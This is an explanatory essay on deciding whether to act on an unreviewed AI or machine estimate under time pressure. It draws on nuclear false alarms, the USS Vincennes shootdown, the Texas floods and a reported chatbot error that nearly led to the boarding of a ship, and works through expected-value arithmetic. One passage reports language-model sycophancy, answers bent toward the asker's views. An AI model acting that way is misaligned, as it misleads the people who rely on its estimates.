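# Acting on an AI estimate before experts have reviewed it: decisions under severe time pressure

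## The decision and its terms

People may have to decide whether to act on an AI estimate before experts have reviewed it when a machine reports a danger and a proper check would take longer than the time left to respond. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer report of five American missiles in flight was a false alarm. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, his decision averted a mistaken retaliatory nuclear strike. On 4 July 2025, officials in Kerr County, Texas, sent an evacuation alert 108 minutes after the first emergency call about a rising river. One of the two officials in charge was away and the other was asleep. More than 130 people died in the floods.

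Neither case involved AI in today's sense. Satellites and fixed software produced the report Petrov received, and human forecasters issued the flood warnings in Texas. It is also hard to estimate how many people died because of the delay in Texas. The county's alert went only to subscribers and reached 1,113 of them, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texts among officials show confusion about missing campers during July 4 floods* (2026), so an earlier alert might have missed many of the same people. A state investigation nonetheless blamed the county's leaders, who were "substantially absent from duty", according to KSAT's *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (2026).

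### Four options

An unreviewed estimate is an AI-generated number, classification or forecast that no qualified person has checked yet. Whoever receives one can act on it now, wait for a review, take a partial step or do nothing.

On 3 June 1980, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, had to decide how to respond to a false missile warning that no one had yet explained. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the night for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, which had no sign of a launch. The controller could have sent the bombers into the air, kept the crews in their quarters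 until someone explained the display, or ignored it. Instead, the controller ordered the crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When the display cleared, the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

Starting the engines meant the bombers could escape if the report was true, without committing anyone to an attack. It still carried a risk, because Soviet officers might have seen the American preparations on their own warning screens and responded in kind. When journalists asked about this possibility at the time, a US defence official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

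Waiting differs from doing nothing in that a check is under way and the decision-maker knows when it must end, though the two look alike from outside. Without that deadline, the check can go on after the chance to act has passed, and waiting then amounts to doing nothing.

### Time, error and probability

The window is the time between receiving an estimate and the last moment when acting on it still helps. It is shorter than the time until the danger arrives, because acting takes time. If a fire will reach a town in five hours and evacuation takes three, the window is two hours. Review time runs from the estimate's arrival to the reviewer's answer, including any wait in a queue. If a radiologist needs two minutes to read a scan but has 40 minutes of other scans to read first, the review time is 42 minutes. A review can finish in time only if the review time is shorter than the window.

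A false alarm is an estimate that reports a nonexistent danger, and a miss is a real danger that the system does not report. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. The American warning satellites looked for the heat of missile engines, which other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground could resemble. Hart and Goldwater described the balance between detecting every launch and flooding the command posts with irrelevant detections as a continuing problem. Whether an estimate is a false alarm also depends on what is being estimated. In March 1980 the system correctly reported the launch of four Soviet missiles, and the projected path of one looked unusual enough to bring senior officers into the assessment. The missiles belonged to a training exercise, so the suspicion of an attack was wrong.

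The base rate is how often the danger occurs in the situations the system watches. The chance that an alarm is real depends on it, but people tend to leave it out. Suppose a fire detector reports 95 per cent of real fires and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one, in a district where fires break out on one day in a thousand. Over 100,000 days there are 100 fires, of which the detector reports 95. On the other 99,900 days it gives 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real, although someone who hears that it detects 95 per cent of fires could think that an alarm almost certainly means a fire.

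Missile warning is an extreme case. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, and four times convened the more senior conference that assesses a threat. None of these events was an attack, so the staff could learn from many false alarms but had no real attack on which to test whether they would recognise one.

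Some systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a system is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at other levels. Calibration is measured over many similar cases, so it does not show whether a single forecast is reliable. A well-calibrated system can also be useless. If a system gave the base rate as its forecast every day, its calibration would be excellent, but the unchanging forecast would not help a town decide which day to evacuate.

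Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it can lead a reviewer to approve an estimate without examining it. The default is what happens if no reviewer answers before the window closes. During the Texas flood, forecasters at the National Weather Service went ahead when they got no answer. They telephoned county officials repeatedly from 3:38 a.m. for a report from the ground and could not reach them. At 4:03 they raised the warning to its highest level, according to a federal audit described in Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*.

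### Who can stop the machine

Some systems act only after a person approves, an arrangement that engineers call a human in the loop. Others act unless a person vetoes the action in time, which puts the human "on the loop". For example, a plant controller might close a gas valve after a sixty-second countdown unless an operator cancels. Where the window is a few seconds, nobody intervenes, and people exercise their control beforehand by choosing the conditions under which the machine acts. The arrangement also determines what happens when nobody can be reached, unless someone has written a different default. A system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows only a veto goes ahead.

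The American missile warning system required human approval. After the false alerts, Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that more were likely but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater agreed, and denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because starting the bombers' engines may be a premature reaction even though it is a long way from war. The harder disagreement is over whether safeguards that worked on a quiet night would also work in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought they might not, according to the National Security Archive's summary. He argued that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles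 at that moment, or if relations had been worse, jumpier officers might have launched the bombers.

A system can also require human approval but leave people little to decide. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, could start a retaliatory strike if conditions such as nuclear detonations and a loss of contact with the leadership were met. A few officers in a bunker would then launch rockets that transmitted the firing orders. The strike still depended on these officers, but they would have been cut off from everyone else, with almost no way to check what the system reported. The National Security Archive cautions that Perimeter's later history remains unclear without Russian documents.

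### How long the window lasts

| Window | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Earthquake alert | The alert outruns the strongest shaking by seconds to tens of seconds, and close to the epicentre by nothing |
| Minutes | Missile warning | About 30 minutes of flight for a land-based missile, less for one from a submarine |
| Minutes | Stroke | Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so hospitals count the minutes from arrival to treatment |
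| Hours | Evacuation from a flood or fire | The time until the danger arrives, less the time that people need to leave |
| Days | Release of disaster aid | The days between a forecast of a flood or cyclone and its arrival |

Any one person may have much less than the total time in which to act. A land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, but Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Detection, assessment and telephone calls used up the rest. Petrov had about 10 minutes, according to Russia Matters.

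The time available to act can also vary by location within a single emergency. In the Texas flood, federal auditors estimated 106 minutes between the warning and flood stage at Hunt. At Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, they found an effective lead time of 26 minutes, compared with the Weather Service's goal of 65. The auditors objected to averaging such figures across a region because the average is accurate for neither town. A county that relied on the average to plan a one-hour review would have had time for it at Hunt, if residents could leave quickly, but not at Kerrville.

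### From missile warning to language models

Much of what institutions know about these decisions comes from machines that do not learn, such as missile-warning radars. A radar of this kind is a narrow detector, meaning that it has one fixed task and its operators can count how often it is wrong. Software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans learned its task from examples, but it can be treated as a narrow detector here because it has a single task and a hospital can compare its results with the eventual diagnoses. The error rate found this way applies to patients and scanners like those in the comparison.

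A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gives fluent answers to open questions asked in ordinary words. It can translate a message, identify a cargo and draft the report in one session, but each task has its own error rate. Testers can measure that rate by asking the model one fixed kind of question about many cases with known answers. Someone under pressure often asks a question that nobody has tested, and the answer sounds just as confident. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes one example, in which a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo and US forces prepared to board the vessel. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials familiar with the US government's AI systems said the government has no single standard for checking the systems' output.

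The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because the older error rates were also incomplete. The 1980 alerts came from a faulty chip in a device that assembled NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. The chip randomly put the digit 2 into fields that should have held zeros. NORAD logged what its sensors detected, but Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 it had kept no records of false data from computer and communication faults. Its spokesmen could say only that such errors might occur two or three times a year.

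The lessons that carry over best concern how much harm a delay does, what happens when nobody answers, whether a second source exists, and how readily tired staff accept what a screen shows. Lessons about recognising an error carry over less well. In 1980, officers noticed that the missile counts jumped about and followed no sequence that a real attack would produce. A language model's mistake usually comes as a coherent account, so looking for nonsense will not usually reveal it.

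A language model may also bend its answer towards the views of the person asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, whereas a radar return does not depend on what the officer hopes to see. Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has warned its forces about this. That is a warning rather than a measurement, but it is relevant to any plan in which the reviewer checks an estimate by asking the same model again.

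### What a reviewer can check

"Expert review" can mean checking an AI estimate's inputs, its reasoning, its fit with other evidence, or the proposed action. Some of these checks take seconds and others take weeks, so there may be time for only one when a decision is urgent.

Checking the inputs means asking whether the data are current, complete and about the right thing. After an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026 and killed an estimated 120 children, investigators found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The note went unread, and the military's data systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Whether or not an AI system proposed the target, these failures were in the records behind it, so a reviewer who checked only the targeting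 logic would have found nothing wrong.

Checking the reasoning means asking whether the conclusion follows from the data and makes sense as an account of the world. Petrov relied mainly on this kind of check. He thought that the United States would open a war with a barrage, but the computer reported only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* records that he also distrusted the satellites and that the ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. The argument from the barrage was quick and led to the right answer, but it rested on an assumption about the enemy's plans and would have misled him if an attack had begun in an unexpected way. Hart and Goldwater raised the same worry about their own side. They wrote that the controllers had been good at rejecting bad data, but asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of it.

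Whether an estimate fits other evidence is a better basis for a decision when that evidence is independent. The American system used satellites that detected heat and radars that tracked solid objects, so a source of error in one was unlikely to affect the other. In June 1980 the false reports arrived only on the circuits from NORAD, while the displays fed directly by the sensors stayed empty. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Strategic Air Command's duty officers had previously alerted the bomber force on any indication of attack, but new instructions after the incident required them, under most conditions, to compare the two feeds first. The comparison was fast because both feeds already reached the same room.

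A reviewer can also check the proposed action without settling the estimate, by asking whether the action would help if the danger is real, what it would do if the danger is not real, and whether anyone can reverse it. This is easier when the machine keeps the estimate separate from the proposed action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared "attention signals", which flag a critical decision without advice, with "action signals", which prescribe a step, in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but players then did worse on the following moves, when they had to think unaided. Attention signals led to stronger play afterwards, and gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals.

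The chess advice was highly accurate, so the experiment does not show how well people catch bad advice. Poulidis and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as an imminent mid-air collision, where a pilot has no time to weigh alternatives and needs the instruction. Staff at a hospital or command post who have twenty minutes can weigh alternatives, so an alert can identify the danger and let the reviewer decide how to respond.

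## Working out whether review is worth the delay

Even when there is time for a review, it can do more harm than good, because acting late usually achieves less than acting at once. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm or expense the action would cause, how often the reviewer is right, and how much of the action's benefit would remain afterwards.

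### The calculation

Suppose an AI system forecasts a 30 per cent chance that a river will flood a warehouse tonight. If the flood comes, staff who start moving the stock upstairs now will save goods worth £100,000. The move costs £10,000 in wages and lost trade, whether or not the flood comes. The manager could first ask a hydrologist to check the forecast, but by the time she answered, the staff would be able to save only 80 per cent of the goods.

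Let p be the chance that the danger is real (0.3), L the loss that immediate action avoids (100, in thousands of pounds) and C the cost of acting (10). Acting now costs C for certain and saves L with probability p. Averaged over many such nights, it yields:

pL − C = 30 − 10 = 20

Doing nothing yields 0, and the other choices count as gains or losses against it.

Waiting brings in three more numbers. Let r be the share of real dangers that the reviewer confirms (0.95), f the share of false ones that she passes by mistake (0.1) and s the share of the benefit left after the review (0.8). If the staff move the stock only when she confirms the forecast, the night can go four ways:

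- The flood is coming and she confirms it (chance pr, or 0.285). The staff save sL, which is 80, and the move costs C.
- The flood is coming and she rejects the forecast (chance 0.015). The water ruins the stock, as it would have if nobody had done anything.
- No flood is coming and she passes the forecast anyway (chance (1 − p)f, or 0.07). The firm pays C for nothing.
- No flood is coming and she rejects the forecast (chance 0.63). Nobody spends anything.

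Adding these up gives the yield of waiting:

prsL − [pr + (1 − p)f]C = 22.8 − 3.55 = 19.25

Acting now wins, by £750. Waiting would win only if the review left more than about 83 per cent of the benefit.

If the move costs £20,000 instead, waiting becomes the better choice, yielding £15,700 against £10,000 for acting now. It stays better as long as more than 60 per cent of the benefit remains after the review. The extra cost reduces the return from acting now by more, because someone who acts at once pays it every time, while someone who waits pays it only on the 35.5 per cent of nights when the hydrologist confirms the forecast.

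| | Move costs £10,000 | Move costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 10 |
| Wait for review | 19.25 | 15.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest s at which waiting pays | about 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing if p is below | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Act without review if p is above | 28% | 44% |

Some algebra brings out what the choice turns on. Acting now is better than waiting when:

pL(1 − rs) > C[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

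The left side is the loss from delay and from real dangers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The right side is the spending that review avoids. In the warehouse, review loses 7.2 whether the move costs £10,000 or £20,000, but it avoids spending of 6.45 in the first case and 12.9 in the second. Cheap precautions should therefore usually go ahead without review, while some delay can be justified for expensive ones.

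The break-even value of s is easier to use as a number of minutes. Suppose the window is two hours and the benefit of moving the stock falls steadily to nothing over that time. Review is then worth the delay if it takes less than about 21 minutes when the move costs £10,000, or 48 minutes when it costs £20,000, including any time the request spends in the hydrologist's queue. But benefits often fall in steps. If an evacuation road will flood at six o'clock, waiting for a review loses little of the benefit as long as it ends early enough for people to use the road, but nearly all of it if the review ends just after six.

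The quality of the review matters as well as its speed. With the £20,000 move, waiting is still worthwhile if the hydrologist passes up to half of the false forecasts. But if the reviewer passes every forecast, real or false, the firm makes the same move it would have made without review and loses £6,000 on average through the delay. Time pressure may push reviewers towards passing everything. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about medicines for imaginary aliens. They found that people under time pressure relied too much on AI advice that they saw before making up their own minds. The size of the effect may not carry over to hydrologists, but it is still unsafe to use r and f from a reviewer's unhurried work in a calculation about a hurried review.

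### Where the rule comes from

The comparison between acting and doing nothing comes from weather forecasting. In the cost-loss model, which the American meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed in the 1970s, someone can pay C to protect against weather that would otherwise cost L. Protection saves money on average when p, the probability of that weather, is greater than C divided by L. For the warehouse, that threshold is 10 per cent with the cheaper move and 20 per cent with the more expensive one. A fruit grower with cheap frost protection and a builder who would have to send a whole crew home should therefore respond differently to the same forecast. This is a reason to prefer a reliable probability to a yes-or-no forecast, as Murphy did. A machine that only raises an alarm has a built-in threshold, and whoever chose it may have had different costs in mind.

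The cost-loss model does not account for review. In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University and a founder of decision analysis, explained how to calculate the value of information before obtaining it. The value is the best average result with the information minus the best average result without it. Howard imagined a clairvoyant to set an upper limit, since no real source can be worth more than one that is never wrong. An infallible hydrologist who answered instantly would raise the warehouse's yield from 20 to 27 with the cheaper move, so no check could be worth more than £7,000. If she took as long as the real one, the yield would be 21, barely better than acting at once. A fallible hydrologist who answered in half the time would yield about 22, so in this example the manager gains more from a faster reviewer than from a perfect one.

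Howard's method also means that information is worth nothing if no possible answer would change the decision. People under pressure often ask for another report without working out what they would do differently after reading it.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area that could never be restored. Once the area is developed, people can't use what they later learn about its value to choose differently, whereas preserving it leaves both choices open. An irreversible step therefore needs a higher expected benefit than a reversible one, even for someone who does not mind risk. In an emergency, this argument can favour either acting or waiting for review, because waiting keeps the options open only while there is still time to act, and missing that chance is also irreversible.

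Spending a little money during the review can sometimes make waiting worthwhile. If the manager spends £1,000 on calling in extra staff while the hydrologist works, and they can then save 95 per cent of the goods instead of 80, waiting yields 22.5, which is better than acting at once. The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 did much the same, shortening the time they would need later so that the command could keep checking.

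### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was about to attack his ship. He fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and height. Its software did not learn, and the crew had to identify the type of each aircraft themselves. That morning the crew misreported the system's data, which were correct according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

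| | What the system recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, nearly 13,000 feet at firing | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identity signal | One code, in a mode that airliners use | A second code, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Path | Inside its air corridor, three to four miles off the centre line | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

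The fighter's code probably came from another aircraft. The crew member responsible for identification had pointed a separate receiver at the Bandar Abbas airfield, which military and civilian aircraft shared, and did not adjust its range as the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew member saw the code once and announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display.

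The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He watched the large displays, which could not show height in real time, and relied on spoken reports for the rest. When one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. A petty officer then began reporting that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

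The report's medical advisers thought that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived. Once the crew were sure they were facing an attack, they fitted new information to that belief. The petty officer and the captain's air-warfare adviser both started from the F-14 label, so the adviser's agreement added little. The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and the frigate's captain judged that the plane was not a threat. Two members of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular civilian flight.

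The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the crew's mistakes to the public. He at first said that the aircraft had been diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor.

On the Vincennes, the people between the machine and the captain made the estimate worse. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that if Rogers had relied on the system's data alone, he might not have fired, so this was not a case of people trusting a machine too much. A reviewer's r and f can be so poor that the unreviewed data would have been a better guide.

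The case also shows that the length of a review is partly a choice. Nobody could have investigated the aircraft fully in four minutes, but General George Crist, who headed the US Central Command, pointed out that the air-warfare adviser could have seen the height rising on the console directly in front of him. A check that takes a few seconds leaves s close to 1. In the warehouse, an instant review as good as the hydrologist's would yield almost 25, against 20 for acting at once. The calculation should therefore start with the quickest useful check, which may be worth the delay even when a full review is not.

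Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether that glance would have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the last report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and this one was not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, then by Howard's test the correct height was worth nothing to Rogers in those last seconds, because it would not have changed his decision. Crist's view seems more persuasive. Rogers had already held his fire once because a piece of evidence was missing, which suggests that contrary evidence could still have changed his mind.

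### Three questions for officers

Rogers could not have worked through a formula during a gunfight. After the shootdown, Crist suggested that the Navy consider a programme to study how stress affects the crews of such ships. Later naval research examined how good officers decide when they have only minutes. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) uses the Vincennes and the USS Stark as its two model cases. An Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark by mistake in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, and the ship did not fire back. The two cases illustrate both errors, shooting at a harmless aircraft and failing to stop a dangerous one.

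The researchers analysed interviews with naval officers about nine incidents in which the officers had to decide whether to fire at something whose intentions were unclear. From these they drew a "quick test" of when to go on thinking. An officer should probably act at once unless all three of these conditions hold:

1. The risk of delay is acceptable.
2. A mistake made by acting immediately would be costly.
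3. The situation is unfamiliar, or something about it does not fit.

The three conditions correspond roughly to the terms of the calculation: whether s is high enough, whether acting wrongly would do great harm, and whether there is enough doubt for more thought to change the decision. Checking them requires no arithmetic, but three yes-or-no answers cannot capture trade-offs between them. For example, a slightly risky delay may be worth accepting if the mistake would be terrible.

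Experienced officers answered the questions differently from novices. On the first question, novices tended to take the range of the enemy's weapon from the manual and to be ready to shoot once their ship was inside it. Experienced officers asked at what range this enemy had fired in the past, how good the visibility was, and what the pilot would have to do before firing, such as change altitude. They often found they had more time than the manual implied. They also agreed in advance on which signs would make them fire, so they could respond faster and therefore wait longer. On the second question, they gave more weight than novices did to consequences beyond the ship's safety, such as an international incident.

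One of the incidents resembles the Vincennes case up to the decision to fire. An aircraft was flying low towards an American cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not respond to electronic requests to identify itself. Only its slow speed was evidence against an attack. The officer in charge of air defence tried to explain why a hostile aircraft would fly so slowly. It might have been searching for the ship, but it would not have flown in a straight line if it were searching by eye, and its radar was not transmitting. After several attempts, the only explanation left was that the pilot meant to shoot blind, which the officer found implausible. He delayed firing and directed his fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. It immediately switched on its identification signal and turned out to be friendly.

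Cohen and colleagues built a course around this way of thinking and tried it on serving officers. In the first experiment, 40 officers took 90 minutes of training and 20 others heard a lecture on a different subject. All of them then judged the intentions of aircraft and ships in simulated scenarios. In one scenario, 77 per cent of the trained officers agreed with an expert's assessment, compared with 43 per cent of the others. In the other scenario, the training made no difference. In a second experiment, with 35 officers and no comparison group, agreement rose from 60 to 81 per cent in one scenario but did not rise in the other.

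The experiments give modest support for the course and very little for the quick test by itself. The quick test was one of four parts of the training, and nobody measured its effect separately. The expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. More importantly, the experimenters paused each scenario so that the officers could write down their answers, and the officers could not fire or manoeuvre. The experiments therefore measured how well officers reasoned during a pause, but did not show whether training helps them stop reasoning at the right moment, which is the purpose of the quick test.

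The test might not have stopped Rogers either. He believed that the aircraft would soon be close enough to attack, so he would have judged delay unacceptable, and under the test that would have meant acting. The test depends on the user's estimate of the time left, which can be as wrong as the machine's estimate.

### Objections to the rule

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows p. A fire detector's records give a base rate to start from, but there are no such records for a chatbot's answer to a question nobody has tested it on. The manager does not need an exact figure, however. He can work out the value of p at which the best choice changes and judge which side of it he is on. With the £20,000 move, waiting is best for any p between 3.4 and 44 per cent, so two advisers who put the chance of a flood at 10 and 40 per cent should both want the review. With the £10,000 move, the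 best choice changes at about 28 per cent, and an estimate of 30 per cent is too close to that point to settle the decision. But near that point, making the wrong choice costs little on average.

The same method works for the other numbers. If nobody knows how good the reviewer is, the manager can ask whether the reviewer would catch at least half of the false forecasts. For the £20,000 move, waiting is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about that share.

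Cohen and colleagues have a deeper objection to probabilities, which is that a single number hides the reason for the doubt. An officer may be unsure because information is missing, because two pieces of evidence conflict or because an assumption is shaky, and each calls for a different response. A probability of 70 per cent could reflect any of the three. They add that people, including experts, tend to be overconfident when they put a figure on their own certainty, and that nobody can base a plan on a 70 per cent chance that an aircraft is hostile.

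They are right about how people should investigate. The officer who puzzled over the slow aircraft succeeded by asking what else could explain it, and no formula would have suggested his explanations. Their argument against using probabilities to choose an action is weaker. An officer can think in stories about what the aircraft is doing and still have to decide how likely a story must be before he fires. The practical answer is to do the arithmetic beforehand, when there is time to argue about the consequences, and to leave the person on duty with a few questions and a threshold.

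Very large losses cause a different problem. If L is large enough, pL exceeds C for almost any p, and people following the rule would act on nearly every alarm. If the flood would cost ten times as much and the move costs £20,000, the manager should skip the review once p passes 7 per cent, instead of 44. Acting at such a low probability may be right for moving stock, where a mistaken move costs no more than a justified one. It is not right for missiles, because firing at an attacker only uses up a missile, while firing at an airliner by mistake killed 290 people.

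The calculation can include this if D stands for the harm of acting on a false estimate. Acting now then yields p(L − C) − (1 − p)D, and waiting yields pr(sL − C) − (1 − p)fD. With the original warehouse figures and D set at 200, twice the loss that action would prevent, acting at once yields −113 and waiting yields about 6. When acting wrongly and failing to act could both be catastrophic, even an imperfect review can be worth a great deal.

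Some people will reject averages for decisions that might leave no one alive to repeat them. They can add a fixed limit, for example that no one takes an irreversible step based on a single source, whatever the result of the calculation. Strategic Air Command's 1980 instruction to compare two data feeds first was a move toward such a limit. But a limit like this also delays the response to a real attack that only one source detects.

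People who have evacuated for a false alarm may stay at home next time. The formula leaves out this later harm, which is a reason to add it to the loss from acting on a false estimate. In the warehouse with the £10,000 move, acting at once is ahead by only £750. If each false alarm later costs the firm more than about £1,200, perhaps because fewer staff turn up when the manager next calls them, waiting becomes the better choice. Researchers have to measure how large this effect is among the public, but planners without a measurement can still work out how large it would have to be to change their decision. They should also count the opposite harm, because a warning that arrives after the floodwater may reduce the public's trust too.

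The last objection is that the calculation leaves out the interests of the people who decide, who may be blamed more for one kind of mistake than for the other. Suppose the warehouse manager expects no criticism for moving the stock needlessly, but expects a penalty that he values at £19,000 if a flood damages anything while he waits for the review. If the move costs £20,000, that penalty is enough to cancel the advantage of the review in his eyes, although the firm would still be better off if he waited. Cohen and colleagues found that experienced officers did think about damage to their careers.

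Commanders in the Persian Gulf were under pressure to fire. After the attack on the Stark, new rules emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before responding, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the airliner's destruction, officials announced that no one would face discipline, though they promised changes to the ships' displays. In Kerr County, by contrast, officials were criticised for failing to act. A captain who knew only these outcomes would conclude that shooting was the safer choice for himself.

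An organisation can weaken this incentive by setting the threshold before the emergency and accepting responsibility for it. Staff can then record the estimate, the likely harm and the time left when they decide, so that an inquiry can judge the decision on what they knew. Crowe defended Captain Rogers on this basis, arguing that his decision was reasonable given what he believed at the time. But what people know depends partly on what they check. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for passing on the reports of a descent without confirming them. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Withdrawing it protected an officer who had acted under extreme pressure, but it also removed the only formal penalty for skipping a check that would have taken seconds.

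## Checking an estimate in the minutes available

On the Vincennes, a glance at one console would have corrected the reported height. For most reviewers, the first thing to check is less obvious. With only a few minutes, they should start with the check most likely to expose a serious error for the time it takes. The table gives an order that suits most estimates, based on judgement and cases like those below rather than on an experiment comparing different orders.

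| Check | Question to ask | Time it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what first made this claim, and from which record? | One call or message |
| Age | When did someone last observe the facts it relies on? | Seconds, if the record carries a date |
| Base rate | Of many cases like this one, how many are real? | Seconds, if someone worked it out beforehand |
| Independent source | Does anything that could not share the same fault also show the danger? | Seconds to hours |
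| Tested range | Has anyone measured the system's errors on cases like this? | Seconds if the answer is on file, otherwise too long |

A reviewer can stop once an answer settles the decision, and the order of the checks should change if one is unusually quick. In June 1980 the American command posts could compare two missile-warning feeds in the same room, so it made sense to start with that comparison. An earthquake alert, such as the false one in Nevada in December 2025, leaves no time for any of these checks.

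### Where the claim came from

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN revealed that the report was false and that the military had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

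The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's cargo manifest, along with other public information and secret intercepted communications. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

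The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format. Rewriting the chatbot's identification in that format made it look like the work of trained analysts but added no evidence. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look and found the mistake.

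All of this comes from anonymous sources. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but Hindustan Times attributes the detail about the boarding party to only two. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*.

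It is also unclear who caught the error. The retellings credit "officials" without giving a rank or a unit, and they differ on how the mistake was found. The Indian Express reports that the officials discovered a chatbot had helped to generate the report, while TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says they found the mistake by examining the underlying information. TechRadar adds that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. A routine review before every boarding may have caught the error, which would mean the safeguards worked, though very late, or the military may have been lucky that somebody happened to ask one more question.

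Asking for the origin of the cargo identification would have led back to one manifest and one chatbot. A person who could read the manifest might then have identified the cargo in minutes, or at least learned that the manifest was not enough to identify it. It helps to ask for the original record, because a summary may repeat the same mistake, and to count observations instead of reports. If ten units forward a message, there is still only one source. The F-14 label on the Vincennes also went back to a single sighting.

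A report written by AI may still be correct, since chatbots read many documents correctly and an analyst who uses one may have checked every line. Staff can make the origin check faster by marking which statements came from a machine and attaching the records behind them. But this adds work to a task that AI is supposed to make easier. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster.

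### How old the data are

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the site's perimeter. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the school from the site appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website.

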